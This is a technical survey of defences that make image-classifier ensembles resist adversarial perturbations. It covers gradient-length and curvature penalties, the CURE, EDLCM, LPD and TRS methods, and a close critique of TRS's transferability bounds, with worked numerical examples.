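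The cause is the curvature of J₂, whose gradient changes by up to 100 per unit of distance, so β = 100 in the definition of β-smoothness. If J₂ had x₁²/2 in place of 50x₁², β would be 1, the same step would raise J₂ by 0.005, and the cosine would be about 0.1. In general, if both losses are β-smooth and their gradients at x are orthogonal and of length l, the dot product of the gradients can grow to 2lβr + β²r² at a distance r from x. This stays small compared with l² only while βr is much smaller than l.

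Kariyappa and Qureshi tried to cover the area around each training image by applying the penalty at noisy copies of the image as well. They used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half the largest budget they meant to defend against. But in 3,072 dimensions, a few random samples give little information about the particular directions an attack will take. A sharply curved member can have gradients that are orthogonal to the other members' at every sampled point but nearly parallel to them along the attacker's path.

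## Making the members smooth

Smoothing the members can lower their curvature, so that the angles between their gradients change little within the perturbation budget. It can also shorten the gradients, which makes each member harder to fool regardless of the angles. For linear members with orthogonal gradients, halving the length of every gradient doubles the size of the perturbation an attacker needs, as does using four times as many members.

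### Gradient length at the training images

The oldest smoothness penalty adds the squared length of the input gradient to the training loss:

J(x, y) + λ ‖∇ₓJ(x, y)‖₂²

Drucker and Le Cun introduced it in the early 1990s as double backpropagation, to improve accuracy on ordinary test data. Like the cosine penalties, it needs a second backward pass. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) tested it as a defence on three image datasets of digits and letters. The networks trained with it resisted FGSM perturbations made against other models, but remained vulnerable to white-box attacks. Perturbations made against these smoothed networks also fooled all the others.

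For an ℓ∞ attacker the matching penalty uses the ℓ1 norm, because the worst small perturbation raises the loss by about ε‖∇ₓJ‖₁. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoided the second pass by measuring the slope over a short step h:

( (J(x + hd) − J(x)) / h )²

Here d points along the gradient, or along its sign for ℓ∞ attacks, and the weight update treats d as a constant. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ version cut the error under attack at ε = 8/255 from 98.9% to 58.7%, while clean error rose from 4.4% to 9.0%. Adversarial training had a lower error under attack, 46.0%, but its clean error was 16.3% and it took 12.1 hours instead of 5.2.

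The gap with adversarial training later narrowed. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) penalised the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Under AutoAttack, a standard suite of white-box and black-box attacks, at ε = 4/255, the model was 51.6% accurate, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training. It took about 60% as much computation to train.

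Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that their result depended on the activation function. With ReLU, a ResNet-50 trained with the penalty was 6.8% accurate under AutoAttack and 16.9% accurate on clean images. With GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, it was 30.0% accurate under attack and 60.3% accurate on clean images. With adversarial training, the same change raised accuracy under attack by only about one point. They attribute the difference to ReLU's kinks, where the gradient jumps and training has no reliable signal for reducing the gradient.

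A model can also have short gradients without being robust. Dividing all the logits by 100 shortens their gradients a hundredfold, but it shrinks the margins between classes just as much, so the same perturbations still fool the model. Multiplying the logits by a large number lengthens their gradients, but it can bring the loss gradient close to zero on images that the model already classifies correctly. Ross and Doshi-Velez saw this happen with defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened predictions. FGSM then often left the images unchanged, but perturbations made against other models still fooled the distilled network.

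### Gradient length over a neighbourhood

Even a genuine reduction at the training images may not extend far. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) repeats the criticism that double backpropagation constrains a model only very near its training examples. A limit over a whole neighbourhood gives a real guarantee. If B is the largest ℓ2 gradient norm anywhere within a distance ε of x, it acts as a Lipschitz constant over that neighbourhood. For any perturbation of length at most ε,

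|J(x + δ) − J(x)| ≤ Bε

This holds in every direction, whatever the angle between the members' gradients. Suppose three members each fail only once their loss has risen by 1, and B = 1 for all of them within a distance of 1. Then no perturbation shorter than 1 can fool any of the three, even if they are identical.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) proved a version for the predicted label in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. A rival class cannot overtake the predicted class within a distance equal to the difference between their scores at x, divided by the largest gradient norm of that difference in a ball around x. If the ball's radius is smaller than this distance, the guarantee extends only to the radius. With a score difference of 2 and a gradient norm of at most 4 in a ball of radius 1, the guarantee is 0.5.

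The guarantee depends on the true maximum gradient size, which is hard to compute for a deep network. Hein and Andriushchenko bounded it for networks with one hidden layer, and warned that the computation required grows quickly with more layers. *TRS* instead searches around each training image for a point with a large gradient, but this search can miss the largest.

A function can have a small gradient throughout a neighbourhood and still have large curvature. For example, A · sin(wx) has a slope of at most Aw and a curvature of up to Aw². With A = 0.0001 and w = 100, the slope is at most 0.01, but the curvature reaches 1.

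Such ripples do little harm to robustness, since a perturbation of length 1 changes the function by at most 0.01, but they can ruin a measurement of gradient similarity. The slope of this function changes sign about every 0.03 units. Because cosine similarity does not depend on length, the cosine between this gradient and a fixed one flips between 1 and −1, however small the gradient is. A gradient limit can therefore protect every member without making their gradients reliably different.

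### Limits on each layer

The Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function is its largest gradient norm over all inputs. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, review ways to limit this constant by constraining the weights. A layer with weight matrix W can stretch a vector by at most a factor of W's spectral norm, its largest singular value. Training can penalise the squares of these norms or divide each matrix by its norm. Parseval networks keep the matrices close to orthonormal, which holds the norms near 1. None of these methods requires gradients with respect to the input. A program can estimate a spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by W and its transpose.

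The product of the layers' norms is often a loose bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most. Forcing every norm down to 1 can also leave a network unable to fit complicated functions. ReLU blocks negative signals, so the gradient shrinks as it passes back through the layers. Luo and colleagues describe one remedy, an activation that sorts its inputs in groups and discards none of them.

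Limiting the Lipschitz constant of each layer also works alongside other defences. *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory* (2020) added a penalty on the logarithm of the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds to adversarial training, and robustness rose against both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks.

With smooth activations, the same limits restrict curvature. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) gives a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the loss gradient in terms of the layers' spectral norms s₁, …, s_d:

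( s₁s₂⋯s_d ) · ( s₁ + s₁s₂ + … + s₁s₂⋯s_d )

For eight layers, each with a norm of 2, this comes to 256 × 510, or about 130,000. If every norm is 1, it is 8.

### Penalties on curvature

The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the pixels. Its largest eigenvalue, ν, is the fastest rate at which the slope rises along any direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, approximated the loss by a quadratic around x. If the model fails once the loss has risen by c, and the gradient there is g, the shortest successful perturbation has an ℓ2 length of at least

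(‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

The bound is exact when the gradient points along the most curved direction. For a gradient of length 1 and c = 1, the distance is 1 without curvature, 0.73 with ν = 1 and 0.13 with ν = 100. With ν = 100, reducing the gradient at the training image x to zero increases the distance only to 0.14. Penalizing that gradient therefore helps very little against curvature this high, if the quadratic approximation holds over that distance.

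For a CIFAR-10 image the Hessian has more than nine million entries. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore penalised the change in the gradient over one short step, a method they call CURE:

‖ ∇ₓJ(x + hz) − ∇ₓJ(x) ‖₂²

The unit vector z points in the direction of the gradient's sign vector, because gradients tend to point in directions of high curvature. In a standard CIFAR-10 network, the average absolute cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction was 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for random vectors. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) starts instead from the largest Hessian norm in a ball around the input. This is the curvature version of the neighbourhood limit on gradients.

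The finite step h is important for ReLU networks. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so two points on either side of the kink have different gradients however close they are, and no finite β satisfies the definition of β-smoothness there. Within each linear piece, the Hessian of the logits is exactly zero, so a calculation at a single point would show no curvature. A finite step captures the change in gradient at the kinks it crosses. Theorems about β-smooth members apply to ReLU networks only as approximations over some chosen distance.

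Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the penalty for 20 epochs. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255 rose from 0% to 36.3%, while adversarial training reached 43.7%. A wider network scored 41.4% against the same attack, 41.1% against 100-step PGD and 44.5% against an attack that uses no gradients. The small differences between the wider network's scores suggest that the penalty did not simply mask the gradients.

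### Adversarial training and the cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training flattens the loss without an explicit penalty. It lowers the loss at the perturbed image, which to second order is

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian. The optimiser can reduce this total by shortening the gradient, by lowering the curvature along the attack or by reducing the loss at x itself.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured a sharp fall in curvature after fine-tuning on perturbed images. Before fine-tuning, accuracy at ε = 4/255 was 38.0% under single-step FGSM but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. Afterwards, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. When the loss is almost linear, further steps add little because the first gradient already gives the attacker most of the useful information.

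All of these methods tend to lower clean accuracy. On the ResNet-18, CURE lowered it from 94.9% to 81.2%, and adversarial training lowered it to 79.4%. In the ImageNet experiment, the gradient penalty lowered it from 84.2% to 77.8%. Increasing the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 then raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 0.9 points and reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

One drawback of smoothing is that it limits the margins on close images of different classes. Suppose two such images are a distance D apart, and the difference between the two class scores has Lipschitz constant L. To classify both with a margin of m, the difference must change by 2m between them, so 2m cannot exceed LD. Lowering L therefore lowers the largest possible margin. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that a local penalty is less restrictive, because the classifier can still change steeply in the regions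 between classes.

Very smooth components can reduce robustness. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the curvature of the activation function in adversarially trained networks. Accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes). They attribute the decline below 4 to the networks being unable to represent complicated enough functions. They explain the decline above 10 by curvature with respect to the weights, which does not show how much curvature with respect to the input is best. They trained each setting only once.

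### An ensemble of low-curvature members

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Adversarial Defense via Integration of Multiple Dispersed Low Curvature Models*, extended CURE to ensembles under the name EDLCM. For each member i, the program computes the input gradient, moves the image a short step h along the unit vector zᵢ given by the gradient's sign, and computes the gradient again. The difference, divided by h, approximates Hᵢzᵢ, the product of the member's Hessian with that direction. Two penalties use this vector:

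L_r = Σᵢ ‖ ∇ₓJᵢ(x + hzᵢ) − ∇ₓJᵢ(x) ‖₂²

L_g = Σᵢ﹤ⱼ cos( Hᵢzᵢ, Hⱼzⱼ )

L_r lowers each member's curvature. L_g disperses the members by comparing how their gradients change rather than the gradients themselves. The total loss is the members' summed classification loss plus L_r, weighted by 1, and L_g, weighted by 0.01.

Dispersing the changes in the gradients does not necessarily disperse the gradients themselves. Take J₁ = x₁ + x₁²/2 and J₂ = x₁ + x₁x₂. At the origin both gradients are (1, 0), so a small step along the first axis raises both losses equally. The Hessian products are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal, so the pair counts as independent under L_g. The two penalties also interfere with each other, because as L_r shrinks the products towards zero, their directions become noisier and the cosine between them less meaningful.

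Zhao and colleagues averaged the outputs of three ResNet-18s and tested the ensemble on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Besides FGSM and PGD, they attacked it with the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps, and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Their ablation on CIFAR-100 gave these accuracies under white-box attack.

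| Training | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.02 | APGD, ε = 0.01 | APGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.2% | 3.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| L_g only | 21.6% | 3.8% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| L_r only | 60.0% | 29.8% | 40.1% | 7.3% |
| Both | 64.5% | 34.4% | 46.7% | 11.4% |

Most of the gain came from low curvature. Like Huang and colleagues' dispersion term, L_g did little by itself, but it added four to seven points once the members were smooth.

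Clean accuracy fell from 80.5% to 76.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 95.95% to 94.7% on CIFAR-10. These losses are much smaller than CURE's, but the perturbation budgets were also smaller. A budget of 0.02 is about 5/255, and the main comparison on CIFAR-10 stopped at 0.01. Accuracy was also far lower under APGD than under PGD, so the PGD figures overstate the robustness. The comparison did not include an adversarially trained ensemble.

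On Tiny-ImageNet, the older diversified dropout beat EDLCM under three of the four attacks at ε = 0.02. Under APGD, for example, its accuracy was 7.5% and EDLCM's was 3.3%.

Zhao and colleagues also measured transfer between members by attacking each in turn with PGD and adding up the error rates of the other two. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.01, the total was 83 for a standard ensemble, 102 with Huang and colleagues' gradient dispersion and 43 for EDLCM. The total includes perturbations that failed against the member they targeted, so it falls when the members become individually harder to fool. A lower total therefore does not show that their weaknesses became more different. An epoch of EDLCM training took 596 seconds, compared with 23 for standard training.

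### Smoothness through dropout

*Deep Ensemble Robustness by Adaptive Sampling in Dropout-Based Simultaneous Training* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents Laplace Priority Dropout (LPD), a method meant to make members smooth and diverse without second-order gradients. LPD refines the diversified dropout of Huang and colleagues and acts only on each network's last hidden layer, which has 512 neurons.

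The program groups the active neurons by activation strength, in bins 0.1 wide, and counts them across all the members. It assigns the fullest bin to the first member as its priority, the next fullest to the second member, and so on. In each member, it keeps a neuron with probability

p = 0.85 · e^(−2z) + 0.127

and sets the others to zero for that training step. The quantity z is proportional to the squared distance between the neuron's bin and the member's priority, multiplied by the share of the member's active neurons in that bin. A neuron in the priority bin stays with probability 0.977, while one far away in a crowded bin stays with a probability close to 0.127. The earlier dropout used a fixed rate for the priority bin and a separate rule for all the others, and LPD replaces this with one continuous curve.

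Wu and colleagues trained three ResNet-18s and tested them with FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and JSMA, which changes only a few pixels. On CIFAR-10 under white-box PGD at ε = 0.02, LPD was 45.9% accurate, compared with 33.9% for the earlier dropout and 7.5% for a standard ensemble. On Tiny-ImageNet at ε = 0.01, the figures were 44.2%, 39.2% and 22.9%. LPD's clean accuracy was slightly higher than the standard ensemble's on CIFAR-10 but lower on Tiny-ImageNet, at 64.2% compared with 67.4%.

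The method took little compute and worked with adversarial training. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 80 seconds, compared with 54 for a standard ensemble and 4,106 for *TRS*. On CIFAR-100, adding LPD to PGD-based adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.02 from 44.1% to 53.1%.

The evidence that LPD makes members smooth is much weaker. A keep rate that varies continuously with activation strength does not limit how the output varies with the input. Wu and colleagues measured smoothness by adding the three members' gradient norms at CIFAR-10 test images, and the median was 0.000000035, compared with 0.07 for the standard ensemble. If the slope stayed that small as an image changed, raising the summed loss by 1 would require moving the image an ℓ2 distance of almost 30 million, though no two CIFAR-10 images are more than about 55 apart. Yet PGD at ε = 0.02, which moves an image by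 at most 1.1, fooled the ensemble on about half the test set. The gradient must therefore grow enormously between the image and the end of the attack. Very confident predictions would produce this pattern, because a logit margin of 18 alone shrinks the loss gradient by a factor of about 66 million.

Near-zero gradients also cast doubt on the measured diversity. The median sum of the three pairwise cosines was about 10⁻¹¹, far closer to zero than random directions in 3,072 dimensions would normally give. A small stabilising constant in the cosine's denominator could produce such a value when the gradients are almost zero. Wu and colleagues also report that LPD withstands ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.32 on CIFAR-100, about ten times the common limit of 8/255. It is more likely that the attack failed to find a useful direction than that the ensemble is robust to perturbations that large.

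## Bounds that link transfer to gradient similarity and smoothness

Orthogonal gradients and smooth members each help in some experiments, but those results do not explain how the two properties combine. *TRS* studies this theoretically by proving an upper and a lower bound on the joint transferability between two models F and G, both of which involve gradient similarity and β-smoothness. Each bound has a targeted version, in which both models must return a label t that the attacker chooses, and an untargeted version, in which any wrong label counts.

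### The upper bound

In the targeted version, the probability of transfer is at most

(ξF + ξG) / ( ℓmin − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² )

The budget ε limits the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. The other symbols describe the two models.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ξF, ξG | each model's average loss on clean inputs with their true labels |
| ℓmin | the lowest loss that either model has for the target label t on any input |
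| B | the greatest length of either model's input gradient, over all inputs and labels |
| S | the greatest cosine between the two models' input gradients, over all inputs and labels |
| β | the smoothness bound, which both models satisfy |

The bound holds only if the denominator is positive, so it covers only small budgets.

The proof starts from an input x on which the attack transfers, and works out what must have been true of the models beforehand. Let g be the gradient of F's loss J(x, y) for the true label y. A Taylor expansion of a β-smooth loss gives

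J(x + δ, y) ≤ J(x, y) + g·δ + βε²/2

After the attack F predicts t, so its loss for t at x + δ is lower than its loss for y. Putting this into the expansion gives

g·δ ≥ J(x + δ, t) − J(x, y) − βε²/2

The same holds for G. The perturbation must therefore make enough progress along both gradients at once.

A lemma limits this progress for at least one of the models. If two gradients form an angle θ, every perturbation makes an angle of at least θ/2 with one of them, so its component along that gradient is at most ε·cos(θ/2). By the half-angle formula, this is at most ε√((1 + S)/2), or 0.71ε for orthogonal gradients. For that model, g·δ is therefore at most εB√((1 + S)/2). The lemma restates the linear geometry for two members, where orthogonality raises the budget the attacker needs by a factor of √2.

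On the way from x to x + δ, that model's loss for t can fall by at most εB + βε²/2, and it started at ℓmin or higher. Combining these limits gives

J(x, y) ≥ ℓmin − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²

The right-hand side is the denominator of the bound, so an attack can transfer only on inputs where at least one model already had a loss this high before the attack. Markov's inequality limits how common such inputs are, because a non-negative quantity with average ξ reaches a value D with probability at most ξ/D. Adding the probabilities for F and G completes the proof.

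The proof does not depend on how the attacker found δ, so the bound covers a white-box attack on both models as well as an attack computed on one and transferred to the other. The untargeted bound also extends to a majority vote of three members. The chance that all three classify an image correctly and an attack then changes the majority vote is at most the sum of the three pairwise bounds, because the attacker must fool at least two members. The bound does not extend to averaging, where fooling one member can be enough.

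### How much orthogonality adds

Suppose each model has an average clean loss of 0.05, ℓmin is 3 and ε is 0.5. The table gives the bound for three combinations of B and β. Its last column gives a simpler bound that does not depend on the angle or the curvature.

| B | β | Parallel gradients (S = 1) | Orthogonal gradients (S = 0) | Gradient length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.057 | 0.053 | 0.025 |
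| 2 | 4 | no bound | 0.34 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.2 | no bound | 0.26 | no bound |

Moving from parallel gradients (S = 1) to orthogonal ones (S = 0) adds about 0.29εB to the denominator, so orthogonality matters most in this bound when the members have large gradients. It hardly matters with B = 1 and β = 1. With B = 2 and β = 4, parallel gradients make the denominator zero and give no bound, while orthogonal gradients give a bound of 34%.

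The simpler bound uses only the assumption that no gradient is longer than B. Within the budget, F's loss for y can then rise by at most εB and its loss for t can fall by at most εB. An attack can fool F only where its clean loss was at least ℓmin − 2εB, which by Markov's inequality has a probability of at most

ξF / (ℓmin − 2εB)

Transfer requires fooling both models, so it cannot be more common than fooling F. In the first two rows, this limit is lower than the theorem's bound at any angle. The theorem improves on it only when the members have large gradients that hardly change within the perturbation budget, as in the third row. Otherwise, small gradients protect each model separately, and the angle between them does not strengthen the guarantee.

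Both bounds are loose even at a perturbation budget of zero. No attack can transfer if the attacker cannot change the input, but with these numbers the theorem still allows a transfer probability of 0.1/3, or 3.3%.

### Assumptions behind the upper bound

The most restrictive assumption concerns ℓmin, which in the targeted version is the minimum loss over all inputs, including images of the target class t. A good classifier has almost no loss for t on those images, so ℓmin is close to zero and the denominator is negative at any useful budget.

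The value of 3 in the example would mean that neither model ever gives the target label t a probability above e⁻³, or about 5%. With ten classes, the predicted label always has a probability of at least 10%, so neither model would ever predict t. Targeted transfer would therefore be impossible, and no theorem would be needed to show it.

The untargeted version takes the minimum over images from the data distribution and their wrong labels. This removes the problem with the target class, but a single confident mistake on a clean image still brings ℓmin close to zero. A network with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 misclassifies about 600 of the 10,000 test images.

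Restricting the minimum in ℓmin to inputs that both models classify correctly would fix the theorem, since the proof uses ℓmin only for those inputs. Every wrong label then has a probability of at most one half, so ℓmin is at least ln 2, or about 0.69.

Even the repaired bound does not apply to a standard network, whose gradients are far too large. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.55. If ℓmin is 0.69, the gradients are orthogonal and β is zero, the bound's denominator is positive only when B is below 0.73. But if an attack raises a network's loss from near zero to 5 over a distance of 0.55, the gradient must have a length of 9 or more somewhere along the path, and B must be at least that large.

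Converting an ℓ∞ budget to an ℓ2 length is valid, because every perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit also lies within the longer ℓ2 limit. But the conversion is loose, and turns the common budget of 8/255 into an ℓ2 length of 1.74. Using the ℓ∞ norm throughout instead would not fix the lemma, because orthogonal gradients do not necessarily give any protection against an ℓ∞ attacker.

The similarity S is also a maximum over inputs, so one input with parallel gradients makes it 1, however dissimilar the gradients are elsewhere. Training penalties and most measurements use averages instead. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, compared the gradients of separately trained CIFAR-10 networks on all 10,000 test images and found a median cosine of about 0.25, with a wide spread. The theorem requires the maximum, which must be higher. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized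 Defenses* (2026) also criticizes the cosine itself because it treats every pixel as active, although robust models largely ignore many of them.

Zimmer and Karame later relaxed some of these conditions by giving each model its own B and β and taking the largest cosine over the data distribution only. Both changes are sound, because the proof compares gradients only at clean inputs with their true labels. They also replaced β with the largest Hessian eigenvalue at any data point, a curvature measure from *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023). This makes the quantity measurable, but the bound no longer follows, because the error in the Taylor expansion depends on the curvature between x and x + δ, which can be much higher than the curvature at x.

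### Boundaries that are close but orthogonal

An illustration in *TRS* shows why a low cosine is not enough by itself. It shows two decision boundaries that run close together while the gradients of the two models are orthogonal almost everywhere. A zigzag gives an exact example. Let z(x₁) be a wave that rises and falls between −h and h with a slope of 1 or −1, and let two members have the scores

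f = x₂ − z(x₁) and g = x₂ + z(x₁)

Each member changes its label where its score crosses zero. The two boundaries are zigzag lines at most 2h apart vertically. The gradients are (−z′, 1) and (z′, 1), and their dot product is 1 − z′². Away from the corners, z′ is 1 or −1, so the gradients are orthogonal.

This orthogonality gives almost no protection. With h = 0.01 and a starting point one unit below the line x₂ = 0, fooling the first member alone takes a perturbation of at least 0.99, and moving straight up by slightly more than 1.01 fools both. Under the linear theory, fooling both should take 1.41 times the perturbation needed for one, but here the ratio is at most about 1.02.

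A limit on curvature rules out such fine zigzags. If the gradient of z can change by at most β per unit of distance, a wave whose slope reaches both 1 and −1 must be at least 1/β high from trough to peak. With β = 1, this minimum height equals the distance to the boundary in this example.

At the top of each rounded tooth, z′ is zero, so both gradients are (0, 1) and their cosine is 1. Because S in the theorem is a maximum rather than an average, it equals 1 for any smoothed version of the zigzag, and the orthogonality elsewhere does not tighten the bound.

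### The lower bound

The lower bound is meant to show when transfer must happen. In the targeted version, the probability of transfer is at least

(1 − α) − (ηF + ηG) − ( ε(1 + α) + cF(1 − α) + ε(1 − α)√(2 − 2S′) ) / (ε + cG)

Here α is the largest share of inputs on which the attack fails against F, ηF and ηG are the error rates of models F and G on clean data, and S′ is the smallest cosine between the models' gradients over all inputs and labels.

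The terms cF and cG measure how far an attacker has to push each model. For a given input, let

d = ( J(x, t) − lowest loss at x + δ ) / ‖∇J(x, t)‖

where the lowest loss is the minimum over all labels. This is roughly the distance that the input must move for t to become the prediction, if the loss for t falls in a straight line. Because the loss may curve, the theorem allows an error of βε²/(2‖∇J(x, t)‖) in this distance. Then −cF is the shortest distance for F over all inputs, with the error subtracted, and −cG is the longest distance for G, with the error added.

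The proof starts from the fact that a perturbation that fools F must move the input some minimum distance in the direction that lowers F's loss for t. Two unit vectors with a cosine of S′ differ by a vector of length √(2 − 2S′), so the perturbation moves the input nearly as far in the direction that lowers G's loss, falling short by at most ε√(2 − 2S′). Markov's inequality then limits the probability that G is not fooled. Subtracting that probability, the clean errors and the attack's failure rate on F from 1 gives the bound.

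Two identical models are a natural test. If the attack always fools F (α = 0), it always fools an exact copy of F, and the attack transfers on every input that F classified correctly. With α = 0, the bound simplifies to

( cG − cF − ε√(2 − 2S′) ) / (ε + cG) − (ηF + ηG)

For identical models S′ is 1, so the square root is zero. But cF is at least cG, because the shortest distance with the error subtracted cannot exceed the longest distance with the error added. The proof requires a positive denominator, so the bound is at most zero, even though the true probability may be close to 1. Allowing the attack to fail sometimes lowers the bound further, and the untargeted version has the same problem.

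*TRS* summarises the lower bound as C − k√(1 − S′), where C and k are positive constants. The test with identical models shows that C need not be positive. It can be positive only if cG exceeds cF, meaning G is easier to fool on its hardest input than F is on its easiest. Ensemble members usually have the same design and training, so they are unlikely to differ this much.

For example, let ε = 1, and suppose every input must move at least 0.9 to fool F but at most 0.2 to fool G. Both distances include the allowance for curvature. If each model has a clean error of 5%, the theorem guarantees transfer on about 22% of inputs when S′ is 0.9, but it no longer guarantees any transfer when S′ is 0.75.

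Even in the first case, Markov's inequality discards most of the information. The perturbation makes at least 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45 progress on G, and fooling G takes only 0.2, so every perturbation that fools F also fools G. The probability of transfer is therefore at least 90%. The same argument works whenever the theorem gives a positive value, and it yields a lower bound of 1 − 2α − ηF − ηG.

A third result in *TRS* bounds transfer without using gradients. It applies to two-class problems in which both models, F and G, have a clean error of at most η. If the attack changes the probability of any set of inputs by at most ρ, and fails on F with probability at most α, it fails on G with probability at most α + 2η + ρ. With α = η = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, the attack fools G at least 65% of the time. Accurate models must agree on most clean inputs, so they must also agree on most attacked inputs if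 these are distributed almost like clean ones. However, ρ is close to 1 whenever a detector could reliably separate attacked images from clean ones, even if a person could not.

### What follows for training

Lowering β lowers the upper bound by increasing its denominator. It also raises the lower bound by raising cG and lowering cF. *TRS* concludes that gradient similarity predicts transfer more closely when the models are smooth. If so, attacks should transfer more between smooth members with similar gradients and less between smooth members with orthogonal gradients. *TRS* uses this to argue for training with both penalties.

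The upper bound justifies part of this. If two members have small gradients and low curvature throughout the perturbation budget, an attack can make both fail on only a few inputs, and orthogonal gradients can reduce that number further. The prediction for members with similar gradients has much weaker support, because it comes only from the lower bound. That bound is usually negative for comparable models, so raising it usually guarantees nothing. The upper bound falls as β falls, whatever the angle between the gradients. An appendix to *TRS* even predicts the opposite, that smoother models transfer less when their gradients are similar.

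Whether real networks behave this way has to be tested experimentally. For linear models, however, *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that under margin-based losses, the transferability of an attack is directly related to how similar the models are.

For deep networks, Zhang and colleagues varied how they trained the attacker's substitute model. They ran PGD at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 substitutes and tested the perturbed images on other networks. Against a ResNet-50, the attack succeeded 79.9% of the time with a standard substitute and 96.0% with one trained using an input-gradient penalty. With Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, the rate fell to 57.1%. Mixup lowered gradient similarity, but augmentations of this kind also mostly made CIFAR-10 models less smooth, so the comparison does not separate the effects of similarity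 and smoothness.

As Zhang and colleagues increased the budget of adversarial training, the substitute became smoother, but its gradients became less similar to those of the standard targets. Transfer first rose and then fell. They suggest that smoothness improves quickly at small budgets and then levels off, while similarity keeps declining. This is consistent with the idea that both properties affect transfer, although they measured average similarity and the lower bound depends on the minimum.

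Zimmer and Karame changed the target model instead of the substitute, lowering the learning rate for a CIFAR-10 network from 0.1 to 0.0001. This increased the network's curvature and brought its median cosine with a fixed substitute close to zero. At ε = 8/255, accuracy under transfer attack rose from 0% to 48%, while clean accuracy fell from 95% to 83%.

They explain this with the upper bound, arguing that a less smooth target resists transfer because gradient similarity falls too. The bound does not support this in general. With B = 1 and ε = 0.5, lowering S from 0.25 to 0 offsets an increase in β of only about 0.17. The experiment is better evidence that dissimilar gradients can protect a less smooth model from an attacker who has to use a substitute model.

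That protection did not extend to an attacker who could query the target. Under Square Attack, which tries random changes and observes the model's output scores, the same reduction in learning rate lowered accuracy from 26% to 13%. A white-box attacker has even more information about every member of an ensemble, so giving up smoothness for dissimilarity is a poor trade against such an attacker. But smoothing can also hurt an ensemble, since Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny found that lowering the members' Lipschitz constants made attacks transfer between them more often.

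## TRS: training with both penalties at once

*TRS* bases a training method on its bounds. The method, Transferability Reduced Smooth training, penalises both the similarity between members' gradients and the size of those gradients. The experiments also test each penalty alone.

### The loss

Let gᵢ(x) be the input gradient of member i at image x. For N members, TRS minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ Jᵢ(x, y) + (2/(N(N − 1))) Σᵢ﹤ⱼ [ λa |cos(gᵢ(x), gⱼ(x))| + λb max ( ‖gᵢ(x̂)‖₂ + ‖gⱼ(x̂)‖₂ ) ]

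The first term is the members' average cross-entropy loss. The rest averages the two penalties, weighted by λa and λb, over all pairs of members. The maximum runs over every point x̂ within ℓ∞ distance r of the training image.

Suppose the gradient cosines for the three pairs in a three-member ensemble are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 at some image, and the largest sums of each pair's gradient lengths near that image are 5, 4 and 6. The average absolute cosine is 0.2 and the average summed length is 5. With hypothetical weights of λa = 10 and λb = 0.5, the penalties add 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 to the loss.

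*TRS* uses the absolute value of the cosine instead of GAL's signed cosine because, it argues, members with opposed gradients contradict each other rather than merely differ.

The loss penalizes the cosine between members' gradients only at the training image, but it penalizes gradient length throughout the surrounding ball. The method therefore relies on smoothness to keep the gradients orthogonal over the distance an attack moves the image.

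The smoothness penalty also links the members to some extent, because each pair shares one point x̂. Suppose two members each have a gradient of length 10 at one nearby point and length 1 everywhere else. The largest sum of their gradient lengths at a shared point is 20 if their steep points coincide and 11 if they don't. Training with this penalty alone can therefore push members to be steep in different places.

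### Gradient length as a substitute for curvature

Under the bounds, β should be small, but it is difficult to penalise directly in a deep network. *TRS* penalises gradient length instead, arguing that this shrinks the network's weights and so limits how fast its gradient can change. Shorter gradients also tighten the upper bound directly.

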